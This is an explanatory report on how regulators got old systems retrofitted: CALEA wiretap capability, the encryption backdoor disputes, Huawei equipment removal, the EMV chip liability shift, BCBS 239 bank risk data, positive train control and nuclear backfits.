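| Installed later, compliance not reasonably achievable | Government pays the extra cost | Carrier counts as compliant |

This was close to what Shavell's model recommends. The government had to decide whether each old switch was worth changing, and because the fund was limited, it had a reason to start where it did the most wiretapping. But carriers with old switches lost nothing by waiting.

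### A decade of delay

The law gave carriers until October 1998 to comply. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General, reports that in March 1998 the FBI and the industry were still arguing about what compliance meant. By then, no carrier had modified any equipment under the law, and the FBI had paid nothing.

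The industry had written an interim standard, but the FBI rejected it and asked for nine more capabilities. RCR Wireless reported that the FCC tentatively accepted five, rejected three and did not comment on the last. Carriers kept installing switches throughout the dispute and would have to pay to modify every one installed after the cutoff, though nobody could yet tell them exactly what the law required. Members of Congress asked the FCC how much the modifications would cost.

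The FBI eventually paid manufacturers for software that carriers could load onto their switches. By April 2004, it had paid or committed about $450 million, according to an earlier audit, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004). But it had not signed an agreement with any carrier to deploy the software at the locations that mattered most to police. FBI staff told the auditors that police could not properly tap switches where the software was inactive, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the staff could not show how much surveillance had suffered as a result.

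In 2006 auditors at the DOJ Office of the Inspector General could not confirm the estimated number of compliant switches, because neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many carriers there were. They also could not tell from the FBI's records whether the FBI had paid a reasonable price, although it had bargained manufacturers down substantially from their first proposals. The next year Congress took back more than $40 million. The office reported in 2008 that this effectively ended plans to pay more landline carriers. After 13 years, the government had spent most of the fund and still did not know what share of the network it had retrofitted.

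### From telephones to the internet

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers that run their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone system. Congress had allowed this for services that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. These providers had until May 2007 to comply.

There was no fund this time, and the FCC told carriers to pay for equipment installed after the 1995 cutoff and refused to create a national surcharge to cover the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. But it let carriers hire "trusted third parties" to help, so small providers didn't have to build everything themselves. Universities sued to keep the law from applying to their networks, but a federal appeals court upheld the extension in 2006.

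The FCC had extended the law to companies that carry data, but not to every company that runs a messaging app or stores people's files. If a sender's phone encrypts a message, a broadband provider can intercept it for police, but they still can't read it.

### Why did CALEA leave encryption alone?

CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's communications only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. Encryption was already controversial in 1994 because of the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration had announced the year before.

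The National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting police listen. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split in half and store at two federal agencies. When a phone with the chip made an encrypted call, it also sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that call, in a form only the government could unlock. Police with legal authority could then collect both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the call.

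Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in this arrangement in 1994. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate false blocks until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but police could not decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government soon gave up on the chip.

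Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government and was evidence that even the country's best codebreakers could make a mistake in designing an access system, but it did not let criminals listen to other people's calls. The stronger objection is that the wrong person could get access even if the system works as designed.

### The engineers' objection

With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys. To give police access, a company would have to keep a spare key or build some other way in. Harold Abelson and 14 other computer scientists argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that either would make everyone less safe.

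A store of keys that could open millions of accounts would attract spies and criminals. Many modern messaging systems also discard each key soon after use, so someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. A company that had to keep the keys for police would give up that protection and find it harder to refuse other governments the same access. The computer scientists argued that nobody knew how to build an access system safely on this scale, and that a failure would expose people whom police had no reason to suspect, though they did not prove that every such system must fail.

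The best evidence for this argument comes from telephone networks. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly tapped about 100 phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including the prime minister's. They used software in the company's switches that Ericsson, the manufacturer, had written for lawful wiretaps.

A much larger intrusion came to light in September 2024. According to the FCC, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into at least eight American communications companies. Senator Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the FCC's chairman, quoting US officials who said the intrusion let China "geolocate millions of individuals" and record phone calls. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.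 Such information could show a foreign government which of its agents the FBI was watching.

The agencies did not say that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. The FCC says they exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Ordinary calls cross a carrier's network without end-to-end encryption, so the hackers might have been able to record some even if CALEA had never passed. Salt Typhoon is good evidence that surveillance data are a valuable target and that large carriers can fail to protect them. The Greek case is better evidence that an intruder can use a wiretap system against the public. In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

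### The police argument

Police object that end-to-end encryption keeps evidence from them even when they have a warrant. A judge can already let them search a criminal's home or car, and *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government statement that the online world should be no different.

In 2019, for example, a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval air station in Pensacola, Florida, and the FBI needed about four months to get into his iPhones. It then found that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda for years. Any accomplices would have had those four months to destroy evidence or disappear.

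It is less clear how often encryption defeats an investigation. The FBI said it could not open nearly 7,800 devices in fiscal year 2017, but admitted in 2018 that it had greatly overcounted. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even an accurate count would not show how many cases failed, because police may find the same evidence elsewhere.

A common objection to police access is that criminals would move to a service without it. According to Martin, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, disputed this in 2018. They thought that the details of any access scheme would probably become public, but that not all criminals would switch services as a result.

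Nobody has measured the harm encryption does to police investigations and the harm a stolen key could do in a way that would let a government compare them. Police can point to cases in which they lost time or evidence. The theft of a key to millions of accounts might never happen, but it could do enormous damage.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used for work, but ten wrong passcode guesses might erase its data. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection so that the FBI could try every possible passcode.

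Apple argued that the software could unlock other iPhones, that police everywhere would ask for it again, and that Congress had chosen in CALEA not to give the government such a power. It did not claim that the software was impossible to write. The FBI replied that it wanted to open one phone and that Apple could keep the software to itself.

The courts never settled the matter. In March the government dropped the case because an outside firm had found a way into the phone. Police could thus exploit existing flaws instead of ordering companies to weaken their products. This can be slow and expensive, as the FBI found after the Pensacola shooting, and it works only until the company fixes the flaw, but it does not require the company to create a new weakness in everybody's phone.

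### Britain's orders to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can issue a *technical capability notice*, a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations, such as by keeping a means of access to data. In January 2025 it served one on Apple. Apple's dispute with the government concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that lets only the user's own devices decrypt iCloud backups, photos and some other data. Under the standard settings, Apple holds the keys to these data, so it can respond to a warrant.

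Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain in February 2025. It wrote that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. The withdrawal did not affect fifteen other types of iCloud data, which Apple encrypts end to end by default. Martin suggests that Apple in effect complied by withdrawing the feature.

New customers lost the option immediately, but people already using it could keep it for the time being. This left new customers with the weaker protection, the reverse of the usual result of grandfathering. Existing users will eventually have to turn the feature off themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts. Apple had set no deadline as of November 19, 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

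The first notice caused a dispute with the Trump administration because it apparently covered customers outside Britain. Computer Weekly reported that a tribunal document from August 2025, based on assumed facts, described obligations that were "not limited to the UK." That month the US government said Britain had withdrawn the demand, but Apple did not restore the feature, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2025). In September the Home Office issued a second notice, limited to British users (Computer Weekly, *Home Office issues new 'backdoor' order over Apple encryption*).

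Apple filed a new legal complaint in July 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches New Legal Challenge Against UK Backdoor Demand* (2026). On November 19, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which officials had refused to confirm for almost two years. The government had argued that even confirming the notice would damage national security, but the judges replied that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*.

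The notice's contents are still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds. Two of these concern whether the government can use such notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the power extends to interception outside Britain. As of November 21, new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection.

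The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police, as it has done for years. Congress similarly described CALEA as preserving the ability to wiretap. Apple regards the notice as a threat to a protection its customers already have. Both descriptions of the notice are partly right, because the protection works by removing Apple's ability to read the data.

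### Carriers and the cost of security

After Salt Typhoon, the FCC tried to make carriers protect their networks better. In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, it ruled that CALEA already required carriers to prevent unlawful interception by anyone. It expected them to take basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in, and fixing known flaws. It also proposed detailed rules, including one that would require carriers to have cybersecurity plans.

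Three trade groups asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and in November 2025 it did, by a vote of 2–1. The new majority argued that CALEA's security duty covered only interception "within its switching premises," meaning the part of a carrier's network that routes calls. It also said the FCC could not enforce the law without first taking public comment and adopting rules. Yet it also withdrew the proposed rules before the public could comment on them.

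The FCC said voluntary cooperation was working better. Carriers had promised to fix flaws faster, control access more tightly, look harder for intruders and share more information. But the evidence that they had done so came largely from their own trade groups, which described steps some carriers had taken "where practical." In her letter two days before the vote, Cantwell strongly opposed the reversal and called Salt Typhoon "one of the worst cyberattacks in history."

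Carriers objected to the government requiring better passwords and prompt repairs across every network, though they did not dispute that these measures make a network safer. The FCC agreed that the ruling could impose expensive burdens on companies regardless of their size or risk.

### Paying to remove Huawei and ZTE

Meanwhile, small American carriers were replacing equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that the US government considers a security risk. Congress agreed to reimburse them but at first provided only $1.9 billion. The FCC had approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, so the agency could cover only about 39.5 percent of those costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*.

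In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which the FCC has since repaid with money from an auction of radio frequencies. The loan allowed the smaller carriers, with up to 2 million customers when they applied, to recover all their originally approved costs. Most had until May 8, 2026, to finish.

By mid-June, carriers had certified that they had removed, replaced and disposed of all the equipment covered by 53 of 126 applications, or 42 percent, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Some of the other projects were partly finished, so the share of equipment still in use was not necessarily 58 percent. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30 percent of the total estimate.

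Most of the remaining carriers received extensions. In the latest updates, about 35 percent reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 percent six months earlier. Others lacked workers, lost time to bad weather or waited for permits to work on federal land. In September 2026, Neenan reported in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* that the FCC had recently granted more extensions.

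The FCC also had to check that carriers destroyed the old equipment. One provider in Utah could not confirm that it had done so properly and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. In June 2026, the FCC extended its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE models to stop more of the same equipment from arriving (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*).

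In 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, at their own expense. BT, the country's largest telephone company, was preparing to spend £500 million, according to TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*. Operators had an earlier deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, which controls calls and data. The government extended that deadline to the end of 2023 because some operators warned that rushing might cause outages.

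ISPreview (2024) reported that BT missed even the later date and so risked a fine of up to 10 percent of its revenue or £100,000 a day. Virgin Media said it had finished on time. The government told Comms Business that operators were still on track to meet the 2027 deadline for 5G.

The comparison does not prove that either approach is faster. Most of the American projects belonged to small carriers, while BT was large enough to plan on spending hundreds of millions of pounds. The British operators also had more than seven years to finish the 5G work, during which they would have replaced some equipment anyway. But the American program suggests that promising payment can slow a retrofit if the money falls short. Carriers had little reason to finish work the government might never reimburse.

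### Would payment end the objection?

One way to tell a dispute about cost from one about safety is to ask whether opponents would give in if somebody else paid. Full funding removed one of the small carriers' main obstacles to replacing Huawei equipment. In the 1990s, telephone companies argued with the FBI about which wiretapping features to build and who would pay for them, but they were willing to build some. Money would not settle Apple's objection to a master key. It would not satisfy the computer scientists either, because they would not have had to pay for one and they deny that the requirement would make people safer overall.

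A regulator can answer a complaint about cost with money, more time or an exemption. If the complaint is that the rule itself creates a danger, a later deadline only postpones it. The regulator needs evidence that the measure is safe, such as a working design that outside experts have tried to break, as Blaze did with Clipper. A rule giving outsiders control over deployed AI models would need the same kind of evidence, since an attacker might steal the means of control.

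Incumbents can also disguise one objection as the other. Chrysler, for example, later installed the catalytic converters that it had called a fire risk. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) says the FCC's security ruling hindered efforts to keep networks safe, although carriers had promised to take many of the same precautions voluntarily. Apple also has a commercial motive, because it advertises its phones as private. But many of the computer scientists who reached the same conclusion as Apple worked at universities and did not share that motive.

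## How were banks and shops made to replace old systems?

Millions of American shops have replaced their payment terminals since 2015, although no law required it. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard had changed their rules so that a shop with an old terminal could have to pay for purchases made there with fake cards. Bank supervisors had less success when they told the world's largest banks in 2013 to rebuild the systems that track their risks. The deadline for most was January 2016, but in 2022 only two of 31 banks fully complied.

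### What a chip does

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies the data onto a blank card has a working counterfeit. A chip generates a different code for each payment, so a code copied from one purchase is useless for the next. Chip cards follow a standard called EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

A chip alone doesn't stop a thief who has the real card, so many countries, including Britain, combined it with a PIN. American credit cards used a signature instead, and the networks dropped that requirement in 2018, according to the Kansas City Fed. Many of the countries that switched to chip cards in the 2000s did so because their governments encouraged or required it. In the United States, the payments industry led the change.

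The American transition would cost at least $6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016). Shops had little reason to pay their share. If somebody used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that had issued the real card generally bore the loss, so the savings from a shop's new terminal would go to the bank. Banks also had little reason to issue chip cards first, because a chip gives no protection in a shop that can read only the magnetic stripe.

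### Making shops pay for fraud

In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced a liability shift that would start on October 1, 2015. It determined who would pay when somebody used a counterfeit card in person:

| | Shop can read chips | Shop can read only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank issued a chip card | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| Bank issued a stripe-only card | Bank pays | Bank pays |

Banks could now pass on some of their losses by issuing chip cards, and each card made it more expensive for shops to keep old terminals. The number of Visa chip cards in the United States rose from 160 million in September 2015 to more than 521 million in June 2019, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*. Most networks also shifted liability for lost or stolen cards, according to the U.S. Payments Forum (2017).

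The networks collected the money through chargebacks, which reverse a payment after the sale. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that shops bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the shift. Nobody had to inspect shops or take them to court, and a shop could avoid the rule only by refusing the cards.

A shop could still keep its old terminal. The owner could compare the price of a new one with the fraud it would prevent, as under strict liability. In 2015, counterfeit fraud on Visa, Mastercard and similar networks averaged 9 cents per $100 of in-person debit card payments. At that rate, a shop that took $1 million a year in such payments would have had $900 of counterfeit fraud. A café might have less and an electronics store much more, since criminals prefer goods they can resell. The networks had given at least three years' warning, so owners could wait until a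 terminal needed replacing anyway.

Visa told PYMNTS that more than 3.5 million locations accepted chip cards by March 2019, up from 392,000 when the migration began. About a quarter of American storefronts had still not switched three and a half years after the shift. Visa also reported that 99 percent of its American payment volume was on chip cards, but this figure reflects the cards customers had, not the terminals in shops. The share of in-person payments in which a terminal read a chip is a better measure. In 2015 it was below 5 percent. By 2022 it had reached almost 90 percent for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, but only 60 percent for prepaid debit cards.

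### Did counterfeit fraud fall?

Visa (2019) reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen across all American merchants between the quarter before the shift and early 2019. The Kansas City Fed's figures for debit cards are less encouraging, and they continue to 2021:

| Fraud per $100 of in-person debit payments | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards: Visa, Mastercard and similar networks | 9.0¢ | 6.6¢ | 9.1¢ |
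| Counterfeit cards: STAR, NYCE, Pulse and similar networks | 3.2¢ | 4.4¢ | 1.7¢ |

Counterfeit fraud on the Visa and Mastercard group of networks fell at first, then returned to its old level. On the other group, which grew out of cash machine networks and traditionally requires a PIN, it fell by almost half. In France and Australia, the rate for credit and debit cards together was about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021. The American figures exclude credit cards and rely on assumptions about how much spending was in person, but these differences are unlikely to explain the large gap between the American rates and those in France and Australia.

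One possible reason is that American chip cards kept their magnetic stripes, which let them work in shops that had not upgraded. Criminals can copy the stripe with a device attached to a cash machine or fuel pump, then make a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. When a modern terminal fails to read the chip, it may read the stripe instead. Shops that have paid for new terminals can therefore still receive counterfeit cards, though the issuing bank generally covers the loss. The Kansas City Fed thinks this kind of copying may partly explain the rise after 2017.

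Fraud with lost or stolen cards also increased, rising from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100 in the Visa and Mastercard group between 2015 and 2021. The lack of a PIN may explain why the rate is higher in the United States than in other countries.

The shift moved losses from banks to shops. In 2021, shops lost 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person debit payments on those networks, compared with 4.3 cents for banks. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas had expected shops' losses to decline as more of them bought chip terminals. Their losses fell on the networks that traditionally use PINs, but not on the Visa and Mastercard group. Cardholders lost 2.5 cents per $100, more than before. The Kansas City Fed could not explain the increase, because neither the law nor the networks' rules on cardholders' liability had changed.

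Chips also do not protect a card number typed into a website. In many countries, online fraud rose sharply as soon as chips made counterfeiting difficult. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found a slower rise in online debit fraud in America. This may mean that chips were less effective against counterfeiting there, since criminals who can still use counterfeit cards in shops have less reason to move online.

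The liability shift was therefore much better at getting shops to replace their terminals than at reducing fraud. It penalized shops for having the wrong equipment, but the old way of paying still worked on nearly every card.

### Rebuilding the banks' risk data

The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that many banks could not quickly add up their own risks. Suppose a large company collapses after borrowing from a bank's offices in London, New York and Singapore. The bank needs to know by the next morning how much it could lose in total, but each office may keep its records in a different system and list the company under a different name.

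In January 2013 the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, published principles known as BCBS 239. Banks were to put senior managers in charge of risk data, build suitable computer systems, and produce reports that were accurate, complete and fast enough to use in a crisis. The largest international banks identified by November 2012 had until January 2016 to comply.

Supervisors then rated each bank on each principle, from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (fully compliant). Few banks received a 4 on all of them:

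| Review | Fully compliant banks |
|---|---|
| Published March 2017 | 1 |
| 2017 assessment | 3 |
| 2019 assessment | 0 of 34 |
| 2022 assessment | 2 of 31 |

The first figure comes from A-Team Insight, a trade publication, which quoted the committee's verdict that compliance was "unsatisfactory." According to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020), average ratings had risen on every principle, but banks had uncovered more problems by examining their systems more thoroughly and widening their projects. The fall from three banks to none therefore does not mean that the banks' systems got worse. By 2022 most banks were at least largely compliant, but progress since 2019 was mixed. The average rating had fallen on some principles, including how quickly banks could produce their data.

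The banks were too optimistic about when they would comply. In the 2019 assessment, 29 expected to comply fully by the end of 2021, and only five expected to take longer. Some later considered themselves fully compliant while still running multi-year projects to repair their data, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). Those banks generally interpreted the principles more narrowly than their supervisors did.

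The committee blamed old, fragmented computer systems and the banks' management. Many projects had too little money and attention from the board. Several banks had not worked out how much one project depended on another.

### Why is old software hard to change?

Engineers can't safely replace old software unless they know what depends on it. Banks use the term *data lineage* for where a figure came from, what each system did to it and which reports use it. Several of the largest banks still lacked a complete record of this in 2022. If an engineer at one of these banks removes a field that looks useless from a loan database, they may not find out until the end of the month that another department used it to calculate losses.

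Mergers make this worse, because each acquired bank brings its own systems and definitions. If one subsidiary counts a loan as overdue after 30 days and another after 90, connecting their databases will produce a meaningless total of overdue loans. The merged bank first has to agree on a common definition, then change every system that used the old ones. The Basel Committee found that several banks had no such common vocabulary.

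Banks also have to keep operating while they replace their systems. One bank in the committee's case studies built new central systems for risk data and moved the data across in stages. Every day it checked the new systems against the ones that supplied them. It retired the old systems gradually, and its staff had to keep doing some manual checks until the old ones were gone. This is safer than switching everything at once, but the bank has to maintain two sets of systems while its business keeps changing.

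Changing a system can also break something that worked. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reported in *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) that changes to computer systems are often the main cause of unplanned downtime at banks. The ECB planned to review how banks manage such changes. A bank manager who puts off replacing an old system may therefore be avoiding a real danger as well as an expense. Customers would notice an outage immediately, whereas poor risk data might not matter until the next crisis.

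Temporary fixes can keep an old system going for a long time. When the pandemic led supervisors to ask for more detailed and frequent figures, some banks had staff compile them by hand. The committee warned that these banks might not be able to keep this up through a long crisis. Some banks have dropped small fixes in favor of a complete solution, which may work better but has pushed their completion dates further back.

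### Letters instead of penalties

Supervisors mostly responded to the delays with follow-up letters and orders for independent reviews. They could also have restricted a bank's business or its payments to shareholders, or made it hold more capital. The Basel Committee found in 2023 that they had "only very rarely" used such measures, and urged them to be more forceful. The committee itself cannot penalize banks, and some countries had never made the principles a legal requirement.

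In December 2024, the ECB approved a new strategy that defined how it would escalate its response if a bank did not fix its problems. It began by holding boards responsible for risk data and planned to move on to the quality of the data and the systems themselves. In November 2025, it reported that progress "remains slow" and that banks' average score for risk data had not improved in a year. According to a summary by the consultancy iason (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, found that banks faced persistent difficulties.

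Banks also have many other problems to fix. At the end of 2025, the ECB had about 12,000 outstanding demands of all kinds, or roughly 100 for each large bank, according to *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026). The ECB planned a review in October 2026 to drop or simplify its follow-up of the least important ones. That could free banks to work on serious problems such as risk data, if supervisors press harder on the demands that remain.

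The ECB has imposed costs on banks over other problems. In 2025 it raised the capital requirements of six banks that had made too little progress in managing loans to heavily indebted companies, according to its *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025). In November that year, it penalized a bank that had not completed an assessment of its climate risks within four months. Mondaq explains that such penalties grow daily until the bank complies. They are easier to apply to a missing assessment than to a mostly finished data system, because the bank has less room to argue that it has done the work.

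### Would a liability shift have worked on the banks?

A shop that kept its old terminal had to pay for the fraud as soon as somebody used a counterfeit of a chip card there. The card networks did not have to judge how hard the shop had tried to upgrade. A bank with poor risk data might pay nothing for years, unless a supervisor decided to penalize it. If the bank failed in a crisis, other people would bear part of the loss.

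But the shops also had an easier job. They could buy a standard terminal that worked with every bank's cards, while each bank had to rebuild a different collection of systems. Either the stronger penalty or the easier job could explain why the shops moved faster.

Gas stations help to separate the two explanations, because they faced the same kind of penalty as other shops but had equipment that was harder to convert. The networks first gave them until October 2017, two years longer than other merchants, then moved the date to October 2020 because converting the pumps would cost more and take longer than they had expected. Even a penalty that needs no inspectors depends on someone being willing to start it on time.

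The card networks could have kept the 2017 date for making station owners liable for counterfeit-card fraud at their pumps, since the shift did not force anyone to replace a pump. Owners facing expensive conversions could have kept their old pumps and paid for the fraud. The delay left those losses with the banks that issued the cards and removed the incentive for owners who could have converted their pumps cheaply. Meanwhile, criminals could go on copying cards at the pumps and using the counterfeits elsewhere.

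## Do disasters get old railways and reactors retrofitted?

In August 1969, two Penn Central trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The next year the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, recommended that the government study systems that would automatically stop a train when its crew made a mistake. Railways did not finish installing one until December 2020. By then, about 300 people had died in more than 150 accidents that the NTSB had investigated and believed such a system would have prevented.

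### How positive train control works

American railways now use *positive train control*, or PTC. A computer in the locomotive stores a map of the route and its speed limits, and works out the train's position, usually by satellite. It receives data from signals and sensors along the track on how far the train may go and how fast, as the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) explains. The computer calculates the train's stopping distance, which can be more than a mile for a heavy freight train. If the train gets too close to a red signal without slowing, the computer warns the engineer driving the train. If the engineer doesn't react in time, the computer applies the brakes.

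Positive train control (PTC) has to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a section where people are working, and trains running through a switch in the wrong position. It does not protect drivers at level crossings or people walking on the tracks, who account for more than nine in ten deaths on American railways.

Railways had to fit equipment to locomotives, tracks and control centers. Because locomotives often run on other companies' tracks, each railway's system also had to work with its neighbors' systems.

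### From Chatsworth to the mandate

On September 12, 2008, the engineer of a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, was sending text messages when he passed a red signal and hit a freight train. The collision killed 25 people and injured 102, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). Less than five weeks later, President Bush signed a law that required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015. The requirement covered lines with regular passenger service and main lines on which the largest freight railways carried toxic gases such as chlorine.

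Congress could move so fast because the House and Senate had each passed a rail safety bill with a PTC deadline before the collision (Peterman, 2008, *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*). They only had to agree on a common version. Earlier crashes, including one that killed 11 people in Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1996, had not led to a national mandate. Chatsworth may have affected when the law passed more than whether it passed.

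The economic case for PTC was weak. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, estimated that PTC would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, about 20 times its estimated safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, pointed out this gap but noted that PTC might later bring business benefits too.

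A more ambitious version could have let railways run more trains and save fuel, which might have offset part of its cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, no American railway was installing it, because it cost more and would have made the deadline harder to meet.

An estimate based on past accidents can also give too little weight to ones that have not happened yet. A ruptured chlorine tank in a large city could kill far more people than the Chatsworth collision did. But nobody could say how likely that was, and PTC would not prevent every rupture.

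### The threat to stop the trains

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office's *Rail Safety* urged the Federal Railroad Administration to report to Congress on the risks to the positive train control (PTC) program. The government was responsible for some later delays. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission halted work on thousands of radio antennas pending a review of their effect on historic and tribal sites. Congress considered bills to help pay for PTC and to change the mandate, but passed none of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2015).

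In September 2015, several of the largest railways told Congress that, before the deadline, they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on lines without PTC. The chemicals included chlorine, which cities needed to treat drinking water, and ammonia, which farmers needed for fertilizer. General Motors had given Congress a similar warning in 1970, but the railways' threat was easier to believe because running those trains without PTC after December would have been illegal, so they could present a shutdown as obeying the law.

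Congress gave in that October, only five months after an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. PTC was not yet working on that stretch of track. The new deadline was the end of 2018, but a railway could have up to two more years if it had installed its hardware, obtained its radio frequencies and met certain other conditions. The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that almost all the railways had taken the extra time.

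The delays led to deaths in December 2017, when a passenger train took a curve too fast near Tacoma, Washington, on a line without working PTC, and three people died. Two months later, the retrofit itself contributed to an accident. The freight railway CSX had turned off the signals near Cayce, South Carolina, to install PTC equipment, and an Amtrak train ran through a wrongly set switch into a parked freight train, killing two crew members.

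Positive train control (PTC) was operating on 87 percent of the required route by June 2019, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019). On December 29, 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The mandate covered 41 railways, 28 of them commuter lines, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*. Freight railways alone had spent more than $10 billion.

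The 2015 extension may have helped because it set conditions that the FRA could check along the way. Under the 2008 law, a railway could fall years behind before it missed the final deadline, and by then so many railways were late that Congress could not enforce the deadline without stopping the trains.

### The American rule for old reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order changes to a reactor at any time, but it must first justify them under its *backfit rule*. A backfit is a retrofit of equipment or procedures that the NRC requires because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. The agency imposed many backfits after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and owners complained that it hadn't weighed the cost. It tightened the backfit rule in 1985.

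A new requirement must now bring a "substantial increase" in the protection of the public or of national security, and that increase must justify the cost. The NRC can skip both tests if the plant is breaking an existing rule, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection," the minimum level of safety required by law. It can also redefine what counts as adequate. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

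The cost test resembles Shavell's model for the old factory. Suppose a new valve costs $3 million and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a million, a benefit of $100,000 a year. If the reactor will close in 20 years, the benefits total $2 million, ignoring interest, and the valve fails the test. If the reactor will run for 40 years, the benefits total $4 million, and the owner may have to install the valve. But the valve must also improve safety substantially, so the NRC can reject a cheap improvement whose benefits exceed its cost.

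### Portable pumps but no filters

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down.

A year later, the NRC ordered every American nuclear plant to prepare for a similar loss of power. Owners had to keep portable pumps, generators and hoses that could cool the fuel if a disaster disabled the permanent equipment. The NRC treated the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the cost. The industry itself had proposed relying on portable equipment, which is much cheaper than rebuilding a plant and can be kept in storage while the reactor runs. Most plants had complied by the end of 2016.

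Filtered vents fared differently. If pressure builds inside the containment, the thick structure around a damaged reactor, operators may have to release steam to keep the structure from bursting. A filter can capture most of the radioactive material in the steam. In 2012 NRC staff recommended filters for 31 American reactors with designs like those at Fukushima, at about $15 million each. Their calculations did not show that the benefits would exceed the cost, but they argued that the figures left out important advantages, such as protection against errors in the risk estimates.

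The commissioners ordered vents that could work during a meltdown, but postponed deciding whether to require filters on them. In 2015 they decided not to, after further analysis found that filters would barely reduce an already low risk of fatal cancer. Several European countries had installed such filters decades earlier.

The backfit rule also limited what the NRC did with new information about natural hazards. After Fukushima, owners recalculated the floods and earthquakes their plants might face. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 against a general requirement to protect the portable equipment from these recalculated hazards. The majority argued that the backfit rule did not allow such a requirement. The NRC could still order changes one plant at a time.

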